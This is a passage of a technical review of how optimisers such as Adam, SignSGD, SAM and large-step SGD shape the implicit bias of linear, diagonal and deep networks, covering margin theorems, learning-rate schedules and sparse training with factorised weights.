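Within each example all features have the same magnitude, so per-example Adam's denominator is the same for every coordinate. It therefore loses its coordinate scaling and becomes a weighted form of gradient descent. Baek and colleagues prove that it converges to the $\ell_2$ max-margin direction, assuming that the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays like $t^{-a}$ with $2/3 < a \le 1$. Solving the two margin problems gives $(19, 13, 11, 5)$ for $\ell_2$ and a range of solutions from $(8,8,7,1)$ to $(8,8,8,0)$ for $\ell_\infty$. In the experiment, full-batch Adam approached an $\ell_\infty$ max-margin direction and per-example Adam approached the $\ell_2$ one.

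On general data the limit is neither of the two. Let $c_i$ be the relative weight of example $i$ in the gradient late in training. Per-example Adam then minimises

$$\sum_k\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i c_i^2x_{ik}^2}\;\,\beta_k^2$$

subject to all margins being at least 1. The weights $c_i$ must in turn equal the normalised Lagrange multipliers of this problem, so the solution is a fixed point. Baek and colleagues prove this for the simplified update above, assuming that the directions of $\beta$ and of the update converge.

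They tested the prediction on 10 Gaussian examples with 50 features. Full-batch Adam converged to the $\ell_\infty$ direction. Per-example Adam converged to the predicted fixed point, which was closer to the $\ell_2$ direction, whether it took the examples in fixed order, reshuffled them or sampled them with replacement. As the batch size rose from 1 to 10, the solution moved towards the $\ell_\infty$ direction. With $\rho_2$ at 0.5 or 0.1, per-example Adam no longer matched the prediction.

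A small batch does not always remove the $\ell_\infty$ bias. In another data set, example $i$ had one large feature, in position $i$, and 0.1 everywhere else. The large features were 1, 2, 4 and 8. Per-example Adam converged to the $\ell_\infty$ direction. For that direction, only the first example is a support vector, so the late gradients come from one example and it makes no difference whether Adam sums gradients before or after squaring them.

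Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps the $\ell_\infty$ bias at every batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1. It averages over the examples before discarding magnitudes, so the gradient whose sign it takes is nearly the full-batch gradient. Smaller batches need momentum closer to 1.

### A stability constant that shrinks during training

The results with and without $\varepsilon$ are two ends of a range. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, described what lies between them for the simplified Adam rule that divides each gradient coordinate by $|g_i| + \varepsilon$. They let $\varepsilon$ decay as

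$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon_0\,e^{-\kappa S_t},$$

where $S_t$ is the sum of all step sizes so far. Under sign descent the loss falls like $e^{-\gamma_\infty S_t}$. If $\kappa$ is between 0 and $\gamma_\infty$, the gradients would shrink faster than $\varepsilon$, but once they are smaller than $\varepsilon$ the steps get smaller too. The two settle at the same rate, and the smallest margin grows by $\kappa$ per unit of $S_t$.

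For exponential loss and step sizes with a finite sum of squares, Wang and colleagues prove that $\beta_t/S_t$ converges to the minimiser of

$$\sum_j\big(-|b_j| - \log(1-|b_j|)\big)$$

over vectors $b$ with all $|b_j|<1$ and all margins at least $\kappa$. Near zero this function is half the squared $\ell_2$ norm, and near $|b_j| = 1$ it becomes infinite, which acts as an $\ell_\infty$ constraint. Its minimisers therefore connect the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ directions as $\kappa$ grows. For the example $(1,2)$, where $\gamma_\infty = 3$, the solution is as follows.

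| $\kappa/\gamma_\infty$ | Limiting direction |
|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | $(0.50, 1)$ |
| 0.1 | $(0.53, 1)$ |
| 0.5 | $(0.69, 1)$ |
| 0.9 | $(0.93, 1)$ |
| 1 (limit) | $(1, 1)$ |

Changing the schedule of $\varepsilon$ never brings the direction closer to the sparse $(0,1)$ than gradient descent does. The same was true of changing the value of a fixed $\varepsilon$ in plain regression.

In their simulations with a fixed $\varepsilon$, the method changes from sign descent to gradient descent near $S_t = \log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma_\infty$. For $(1,2)$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, this gives the 6.1 found above. They have not proved this formula.

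The theorem does not extend to Adam itself, and the experiments suggest that it would fail there. The average final distance from the predicted point was 0.09 for the simplified rule and 0.84 for both Adam and RMSProp.

### Learning-rate schedules

Gronich and Vardi showed that Adam's bias can also change with the learning rate, even with full batches and $\varepsilon=0$. Let the learning rate be proportional to $t^s$, so that $s=0$ is a constant rate and negative $s$ is a decaying one. Let $L$ be the degree to which the model scales with its weights: doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^L$. For diagonal, fully connected linear and ReLU networks without bias terms, $L$ is the depth. The behaviour changes at

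$$s = \frac1L - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = \frac1L - \frac12.$$

Both thresholds follow from a rough calculation. Sign descent moves the weights a distance of about $t^{s+1}$, so the margin grows like $t^{L(s+1)}$. If $L(s+1) < 1$, or $s<1/L-1$, the loss falls more slowly than exponentially. The gradient then hardly changes over the steps that Adam averages, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

For larger $s$, sign descent would shrink the gradient faster than the square root of Adam's average of squared gradients can decay. The average keeps at least a fraction $\rho_2$ of its value at every step, so its root keeps at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho_2}$. If the gradient falls faster than that, Adam's steps shrink until the two rates match. The loss therefore falls roughly like $\rho_2^{t/2}$ whatever the learning rate, and with $\rho_2 = 0.999$ it halves about every 1,400 steps.

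At this pace the margin grows like $t$ and the weights like $t^{1/L}$, so the weights move by about $t^{1/L-1}$ per step. Since the learning rate is $t^s$, the ratio of the averaged gradient to the root of the averaged square must shrink like $t^{-\delta}$ with $\delta = s - (1/L-1)$. Apart from the steady decay of old terms, each new squared gradient then raises the average by a fraction of about $t^{-2\delta}$. The second threshold is $\delta = 1/2$, because these fractions have a finite sum exactly when $\delta > 1/2$. In that case early gradients keep a permanent share of the denominator and the relative factors of the coordinates freeze as they do in AdaGrad, whereas below the threshold late gradients eventually outweigh early ones.

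| $L$ | Thresholds for $s$ | Constant rate ($s=0$) | Rate $t^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ and $0.5$ | $\ell_\infty$ under a condition | $\ell_\infty$ |
| 2 | $-0.5$ and $0$ | $\ell_\infty$ under a condition | $\ell_\infty$ under a condition |
| 3 | $-0.67$ and $-0.17$ | weighted $\ell_2$, depends on the path | $\ell_\infty$ under a condition |

These margins are defined by norms of the weights, and for $L\ge2$ the theorems guarantee only stationary points. Below the first threshold, Gronich and Vardi assume that the direction of the weights converges. From the first threshold to the second, they also assume that the direction of the gradient converges to a vector without zero entries. A constant rate lies on the first threshold for $L=1$ and on the second for $L=2$, so the gradient condition applies in both cases. A diagonal network that approaches a sparse direction violates this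 condition, because the weights of a vanishing coefficient receive vanishing gradients. The theorem therefore does not rule out a sparse solution for Adam with a constant rate on a two-layer network.

Above the second threshold, no fixed norm describes Adam. Gronich and Vardi prove that if Adam minimised some function of the weights in this way on every data set, then in linear networks with one unit per layer that function would have to be constant. For wider fully connected linear networks, they prove the same for convex functions, which include every squared norm. The proof uses two examples proportional to $(B,1)$ and $(M,0)$, with $M > B > 1$. The second has the same role as $(10,0)$ in the AdaGrad example. Its early gradients fix the relative factors, and varying the starting point can make the final weights point in any direction within a region.

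In each run, Adam still approaches a stationary point for a weighted $\ell_2$ norm of the parameters, with coefficients that depend on the run. In a diagonal network, the smallest weighted sum of squares of the $L$ factors of a fixed $\beta_i$ is proportional to $|\beta_i|^{2/L}$. With a constant learning rate and at least three layers, Adam's limit is therefore related to a weighted $\ell_{2/L}$ quasi-norm, like that of gradient descent, rather than the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

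Gronich and Vardi tested the three regimes on a three-layer ReLU network that classified 1,024 handwritten digits from MNIST as even or odd. They divided the initial weights by 10,000 and trained with $\varepsilon = 0$ to a loss of $10^{-20}$. The $\ell_\infty$ margin was largest for $t^{-0.7}$, lower for $t^{-0.5}$ and $t^{-0.3}$, and lowest for $t^{-0.1}$ and a constant rate. For all schedules from $t^{-0.5}$ upwards, the loss fell at close to the predicted rate.

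They also ran the experiment with ordinary initial weights, stopping at a loss of $10^{-10}$ or after a million steps. The default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ made little difference for most of training. Near the end, it lowered the $\ell_\infty$ margin of the faster-decaying schedules and raised their $\ell_2$ margin, but the three regimes kept their order. On this small problem, the schedule therefore affected the $\ell_\infty$ margin more than $\varepsilon$ did.

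### Depth and the ℓ∞ margin

For sign descent on a diagonal network of depth $L$, Jacobs and colleagues derive a margin that does not depend on depth. Sign descent favours solutions whose largest weight is small. When the factors are balanced, the largest weight is $\max_i|\beta_i|^{1/L}$, and minimising this is the same as minimising $\max_i|\beta_i|$ for every $L$. The limit should therefore be an $\ell_\infty$ solution, which is usually dense.

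Jacobs and colleagues trained diagonal networks of different depths on 80 Gaussian examples with 100 features, labelled by a classifier whose first two coefficients were 1 and the rest zero. They used the exponential loss and trained for 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.01, starting close to a saddle point. With sign descent and with Adam, deeper networks gave much sparser classifiers that concentrated on the two relevant features. Gradient descent with ten layers did not converge. They attribute the sparsity to the slow movement of coefficients near zero.

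Both findings can be right, because the theorem describes a limit that a deep network cannot reach in practice. Suppose the weights of a relevant coefficient have reached 2, while those of an irrelevant one have reached only 1.4 because its gradient kept changing sign. The irrelevant coefficient is then 70 per cent of the relevant one with one layer, 49 per cent with two and 3 per cent with ten. If both sets of weights now grow at the same speed, the gap of 0.6 stays constant while the ratio of the weights approaches 1. With ten layers, the irrelevant coefficient returns to 70 per cent of the relevant one only when the larger weights reach about 17, which makes the relevant coefficient about $2\times10^{12}$. Training would have stopped long before then, because double-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-m}$ to zero once the margin $m$ exceeds about 745.

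The finite length of the run is a more likely cause of the sparsity than the learning-rate schedule. The schedule result could also explain the sparsity for Adam, since ten layers and a constant rate put it in the regime tied to $\ell_{2/L}$. But that result does not apply to sign descent, which gave classifiers similar to Adam's at every depth in this experiment. Because the run is finite, the sparsity depends on when training stops and how it starts, and a theorem about the limiting margin cannot predict it.

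### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flatter solutions by taking each gradient at a point where the loss is higher, a distance $r$ from the current weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, prove that SAM keeps the $\ell_2$ direction of gradient descent when the coefficients are trained directly, but that its behaviour changes with two layers, even on the single example $(1,2)$. If SAM measures the distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every coefficient whose weights start below $r$ shrinks to zero. The direction then tends to $(1,0)$ if only the first coordinate starts above $r$, and if neither does, the network learns nothing. With the usual $\ell_2$ distance, the limit is again the $\ell_1$ direction $(0,1)$, provided that the loss goes to zero and the direction converges. Early in training, however, the coefficient of the weaker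 feature can be the larger one. If all weights start at $0.7r$, its relative growth rate is initially almost three times that of the other coefficient. Moon and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained on MNIST with SAM put relatively more emphasis on faint background pixels than those trained with gradient descent, which is consistent with the faster early growth of weak features.

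## Evidence from trained neural networks

A non-linear network has no coefficient vector β, so researchers looking for a sparsity bias in one have to measure something else. Some count zero weights, some count hidden units that stay inactive, and some only compare test error. These measures can give conflicting results. For example, a network may lose a little accuracy when most of its weights are zero, or have many inactive units and no zero weights.

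### Initialisation scale in ReLU networks

In the earliest of these experiments, Woodworth and colleagues multiplied the standard random starting weights of ReLU networks by a factor α, which they varied. A hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. One network had a single hidden layer of 5,000 units and classified MNIST digits. They tuned the learning rate separately for each α, and every network reached 100% training accuracy.

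The test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, on top of random hidden units, gave 2.7%, so with a large α the full network was only slightly better than a linear model on fixed random features, as expected in the kernel regime. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly.

In all the experiments, the standard scale, α = 1, gave good test error and was close to the edge of the kernel regime. On MNIST, the error was flat below α = 2, whereas in sparse regression it tended to keep falling as α shrank. Ordinary networks may therefore gain little from starting with smaller weights.

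These results concern test error and how far the tangent kernel moves, not sparsity. The closest analogue to a sparse solution comes from networks with one input and 10,000 hidden units, which Woodworth and colleagues trained to fit a few points. For large α, the fitted curve was smooth, and its shape depended on the relative scale of the two layers. For small α, it consisted of straight segments between the points, whatever the relative scale. Such a curve bends only at isolated points and minimises the integral of $|f''|$, an $\ell_1$ norm of the second derivative. Similarly, unequal starting weights in the diagonal network affect the solution for large α but not in the limit of small α.

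### Large steps and inactive units

Mini-batch noise normally fades as a network fits its data, but a large step size can prevent the fit. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that SGD with one example per step is exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with random noise added to the targets. The variance of this noise is proportional to the current loss. If the steps are so large that the weights bounce across a valley in the loss, the loss stays roughly constant. The noise then persists, and SGD acts like training with label noise, which drives a diagonal network towards sparse solutions.

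They prove that the bouncing can last forever in a model with one weight, $y = x\theta^2$. For inputs between $a$ and $b$ and a true θ of 1, the proof covers step sizes between $1/a^2$ and $1.25/b^2$. Such step sizes exist only if $b$ is less than 12% larger than $a$, so the theorem covers only inputs of nearly equal size.

They trained their diagonal network on 80 Gaussian examples with 200 features and 20 non-zero true coefficients, starting from the equivalent of α = 0.05. The standard phase-transition formula predicts that exact $\ell_1$ minimisation recovers such a target from about 66 examples, so 80 were enough. One run used a small step size throughout. Three others used a large one for the first 10, 30 or 50% of training and then reduced it. During the large-step phase, the training loss stayed near 0.03 but the number of non-zero coefficients kept falling. The longer this phase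 lasted, the sparser the final solution and the lower its test loss. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not reach the sparsest solution, which agrees with the experiments of Even and colleagues on centred features.

In deep networks, "sparse features" refers to the outputs of hidden units. Andriushchenko and colleagues define a feature sparsity coefficient as the average fraction of units in a layer whose outputs are non-zero and distinct over the training set. Two units with a correlation of at least 0.95 count as one. A lower coefficient means sparser features, but the weights can all be non-zero. They conjecture that the noise shrinks the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights. An inactive ReLU unit contributes nothing to these derivatives, so the noise would favour units that are active on few examples.

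Smaller networks behaved as the conjecture predicts. A network with 100 hidden units, fitted to 12 points in a one-dimensional regression, learned a curve with fewer bends when the large-step phase was longer, because more of its units became inactive. Another network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, was trained on 50 examples labelled by a network with two units per layer. All step-size schedules reached a training loss of about 0.001, but longer large-step phases gave sparser features and lower test loss.

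The largest experiments used DenseNet-100, a convolutional image classifier, without weight decay. Without momentum or data augmentation, the test error on CIFAR-100 was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. Near the output, the sparsity coefficient was typically 50 to 60% with small steps and 10 to 20% with large ones. The same trends appeared on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, and after adding momentum and data augmentation.

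Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether the sparser features caused the lower error. In their experiments with ResNets, another family of networks, training with small steps left the early and middle layers very close to their random starting weights, so those networks had hardly learned any features. Large steps may have lowered the error by moving these layers further from their starting weights, with sparsity as a side effect.

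### Adam and SGD in fine-tuning

Jacobs and colleagues compared Adam and SGD on pretrained networks. They replaced each network's output layer with a random one and continued training all the weights on a new task. The networks were ResNet-18, ViT-Large, a transformer that classifies images, and BERT-base, a language model. The new tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, classifying flower photographs, and deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC).

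They chose the best learning rate for each method from a range of values, then ran SGD again at Adam's best rate. The table gives validation accuracy.

| Model and task | SGD at Adam's rate | Tuned SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.2% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18, flowers | 1.2% | 62.1% | 80.5% |
| ViT-Large, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| ViT-Large, flowers | 1.0% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
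| BERT-base, MRPC | 43.9% | 84.8% | 86.0% |

Comparing SGD and Adam at equal learning rates is unfair because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whereas SGD multiplies the rate by the gradient, which is usually far below 1. With ViT-Large on CIFAR-10 and a rate of 0.0001 for both methods, the weights moved a total $\ell_1$ distance of about 460 under SGD and 454,000 under Adam. A network whose weights have barely moved will score badly whether or not it started near a saddle. The first column therefore does not show that SGD with a small learning rate cannot escape saddle points, although Jacobs and colleagues read it as evidence of this.

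The argument for small learning rates is that fine-tuning should not change a trained network too much. By that standard, how far the weights move matters more than the learning rate. On this task, tuned SGD used a learning rate 100 times Adam's, but its weights moved only about one eighteenth as far.

The comparison with tuned SGD is more informative. Adam did better on all five tasks, but by at most 1.6 points on four of them, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for ViT-Large on CIFAR-10 and for BERT-base. On the fifth, ResNet-18 on flowers, Adam led by 18 points after 15 passes over the data. Results from such a short run reflect training speed as well as the solution each method tends to reach. Wilson and colleagues found that SGD beat Adam on CIFAR-10 when training from scratch, so the ranking also depends on the starting point.

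Jacobs and colleagues also computed the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian after training. The networks trained with Adam had fewer negative eigenvalues, and these were closer to zero, which fits the claim that Adam gets further from saddles. But the spectra varied a lot between runs, perhaps because of the random output layer.

The distances allow a rough test of whether Adam's solution is sparser, which none of these measurements establishes. If $k$ weights move by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, the squared ratio of the $\ell_1$ distance to the $\ell_2$ distance equals $k$. For ViT-Large, which has about 300 million weights, the average distances give the following values.

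| Task | Tuned SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 million | 130 million |
| Flowers | 10 million | 170 million |

Adam therefore spread its changes over roughly ten times as many weights as SGD did. SGD's distance on CIFAR-10 varied widely between runs, so the first row is only approximate. Adam's wider spread is consistent with its behavior in plain linear regression, where it gives weak and strong features coefficients of similar size. In these experiments, Adam's advantage in fine-tuning did not come from changing only a few weights.

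In a further test, Jacobs and colleagues compared base Llama language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with their fine-tuned versions, whose training had partly used AdamW. In a transformer's attention layers, the query and key weight matrices are multiplied together, much like the factors in a diagonal network. If sign descent with decoupled decay describes this training, the difference between the $\ell_1$ norms of the two matrices should shrink. It shrank in every layer, but so did the difference between their squared $\ell_2$ norms, which gradient flow with weight decay would reduce. The two differences are in different units, so comparing their sizes cannot determine which description fits better.

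### Pruning with two factors per weight

Factorised weights can also be used to train sparse networks. Weight decay on two factors is equivalent to an $\ell_1$ penalty on their product. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) factorise every weight of a network in this way, train it as usual, and then multiply the factors together to return the network to its original form. On ResNet-18, the extra factors made each training iteration less than 5% slower. Such experiments test an explicit penalty as well as the geometry of the factors, so they are only indirect evidence for an implicit bias.

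Ziyin and Wang's main measure is the compression ratio, the total number of weights divided by the number of non-zero weights. On CIFAR-10, the full ResNet-18 reached 93% accuracy. It stayed above 90% at a ratio of 500, which leaves about 22,000 of its 11 million weights. They report that the compressed network was five times sparser than any competing method's at that accuracy.

Their magnitude pruning baseline, which deletes the smallest weights, was much weaker than it should have been and fell to chance accuracy at a compression ratio of only 10. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, applied magnitude pruning to the same architecture and data and stayed within five points of the full network's accuracy at a ratio of 211. Two-factor training reached 466 in their experiments, a little more than twice the ratio for magnitude pruning on this network.

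Compression aims to lose as little accuracy as possible, but sparsity can also improve accuracy when there are few examples and many features. Ziyin and Wang tested this on six medical data sets, which averaged about 300 patients and 40,000 gene measurements per patient. They multiplied each gene's measurement by a trainable gate and applied weight decay to the gates and to the weights that followed, which penalises whole genes. A linear model combined with a neural network and trained this way was more accurate than HSIC-Lasso, an established non-linear selection method, on five of the six data sets. On one breast cancer data set, for example, its accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 23.5% for HSIC-Lasso.

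An ordinary neural network without factors scored much lower on most of the data sets, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the network had a different architecture and no linear model beside it. With ordinary weight decay, it also scored below 4% on four data sets, although guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. HSIC-Lasso is the more credible baseline, and the results of that comparison agree with the linear theory.

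### More than two factors

Kolb and colleagues split each weight into two, three or four factors. Each added factor makes weight decay favour zeros more strongly. They compared the results with magnitude pruning and SynFlow, a method that removes weights before training and does well at extreme sparsity. The table gives the highest compression ratio at which each method's accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the full network's.

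| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 466 | 484 | 60 |
| Three factors | 573 | 440 | 67 |
| Four factors | 445 | 215 | 13 |
| Magnitude pruning | 211 | 37 | 60 |
| SynFlow | 210 | 46 | 24 |

A ratio of 60 means that 98.3% of the weights are zero, and a ratio of 573 means 99.8%. The best factorised network was about ten times sparser than the best pruned one for VGG-19, but barely sparser on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of these tasks. When accuracy had fallen by ten points, the ratios on Tiny ImageNet were 161 for three factors and 133 for magnitude pruning. Four factors did worse than three in every column, even though they favour zeros more strongly. Kolb and colleagues found that using more than four factors did not increase sparsity further.

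Training becomes harder when each weight is a product of more factors. If every factor starts at the usual scale for a weight, the product is far too small. Even if the factors are rescaled to give the product the usual variance, most products of several Gaussian factors are close to zero and a few are very large. Many weights then start so near a saddle point that they never move. Kolb and colleagues avoid this by discarding starting values that are too small or too large.

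They also found that the learning rate determines whether a factorised network becomes sparse. In a small fully connected network with four factors per weight, training with a large learning rate set 99.4% of the weights to zero. With a small rate, the network did not become sparse but was equally accurate on test data. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing the lower error in the DenseNet results to sparser features.

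The penalty alone does not explain the success of factorised training. Kolb and colleagues trained the same small architecture on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty and then deleted the smallest weights. At 80% test accuracy, this network needed twice as many weights as one trained with two factors per weight, although the two training problems have the same minima. SGD on the $\ell_1$ penalty tends to overshoot zero because the penalty's gradient is as large for small weights as for large ones. Factorised weights move more slowly near zero and can settle there.

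### Changing the decay during training

Under gradient flow, the product of two equal factors can shrink to zero but cannot change sign. *Mask in the Mirror* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2024) removes this restriction with a method called PILoT, which starts the factors $m$ and $w$ with $m^2 - w^2 = 1$ so that their product can pass through zero. PILoT increases the weight decay while the network is still too dense and its training accuracy is improving, and reduces the decay in the second half of training.

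In its first test, on a diagonal network with 40 examples, 100 features and 5 non-zero coefficients, PILoT recovered the true coefficients from random starting values. Training from equal factors failed under every decay schedule tested, because coefficients that start with the wrong sign cannot reach their targets.

They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs. Their baseline was soft threshold reparameterisation (STR), a pruning method that learns the magnitude below which it sets weights to zero. The table gives accuracy, with the exact percentage of zero weights in brackets. The full network reached 77.0% accuracy.

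| Approximate sparsity | STR | Equal factors, constant decay | PILoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.2% (79.6) | 72.6% (79.0) | 75.6% (80.0) |
| 90% | 74.0% (90.6) | 71.8% (89.3) | 74.0% (91.0) |
| 95% | 70.4% (95.0) | 69.5% (94.5) | 71.3% (95.0) |
| 98% | 61.5% (98.1) | 62.7% (98.2) | 64.1% (98.2) |

On ImageNet, factorised training with a constant decay was worse than STR except at the highest sparsity. PILoT was slightly worse than STR at 80% sparsity, equal at 90% and better from 95% upwards. These gains are much smaller than one would expect from the compression ratios on CIFAR-10. With equal factors and constant decay, starting from a trained network raised accuracy at 80% sparsity from 72.6% to 75.5%.

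Jacobs and Burkholz also used the product $m\odot w$ without weight decay, in methods that alternate between training and deleting small weights. The product improved the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Gradient flow predicts only a weak implicit bias here, so the improvement may not be evidence of one. With $m^2 - w^2 = 1$, the preconditioner on a weight $\beta$ is $\sqrt{1+4\beta^2}$, so a weight of size 0.1 moves only 2% faster than a weight at zero. Large steps and mini-batch noise may have strengthened the bias by reducing the balance $m^2 - w^2$ during training, or the product may have helped for another reason.

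### Factorised weights with AdamW

The pruning results do not necessarily hold for adaptive optimisers. Jacobs and colleagues trained a factorised ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes over the data, using either Adam with coupled weight decay or AdamW, whose decay is decoupled. They tried two and ten factors per weight and two decay strengths.

| Factors | Decay | AdamW accuracy | Coupled Adam accuracy |
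|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 76.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 73.2% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 62.2% | 0.6% |

AdamW showed a clear bias towards a small $\ell_1$ norm only when ten factors were combined with strong weight decay. This matches the theory of sign descent, in which decoupled decay approaches an $\ell_1$ penalty only as the number of factors grows. The bias was accompanied by lower accuracy, which fell from 76.2% with two factors to 62.2% with ten.

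The theory can also explain why strong decay was needed. It predicts sparsity when the factors are balanced, but the runs started far from balance, with one factor close to the ordinary weight and the others close to 1. If AdamW acts like sign descent, the imbalance shrinks exponentially with the decay strength times the sum of the learning rates. That sum is about 63 for these runs, assuming an average rate of half the peak of 0.001. A decay of 0.1 would then remove more than 99% of the imbalance, while a decay of 0.0001 would remove less than 1% and leave the factors far from balanced.

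Comparing coupled Adam and AdamW at the same decay strength is as misleading as comparing Adam and SGD at the same learning rate. Coupled Adam rescales the decay together with the gradient, so the decay alone can produce a full-sized step towards zero wherever the loss gradient is small. This is why a decay strength of 0.1 destroyed the network under coupled Adam but gave the best result under AdamW.

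The measure of sparsity is also weaker here than in the pruning experiments. An $\ell_1$ norm can fall because many weights reach zero or because all of them shrink. Shrinking all the weights may not make a network easier to prune. Deleting the smallest weights at each setting and measuring the remaining accuracy would distinguish the two cases.
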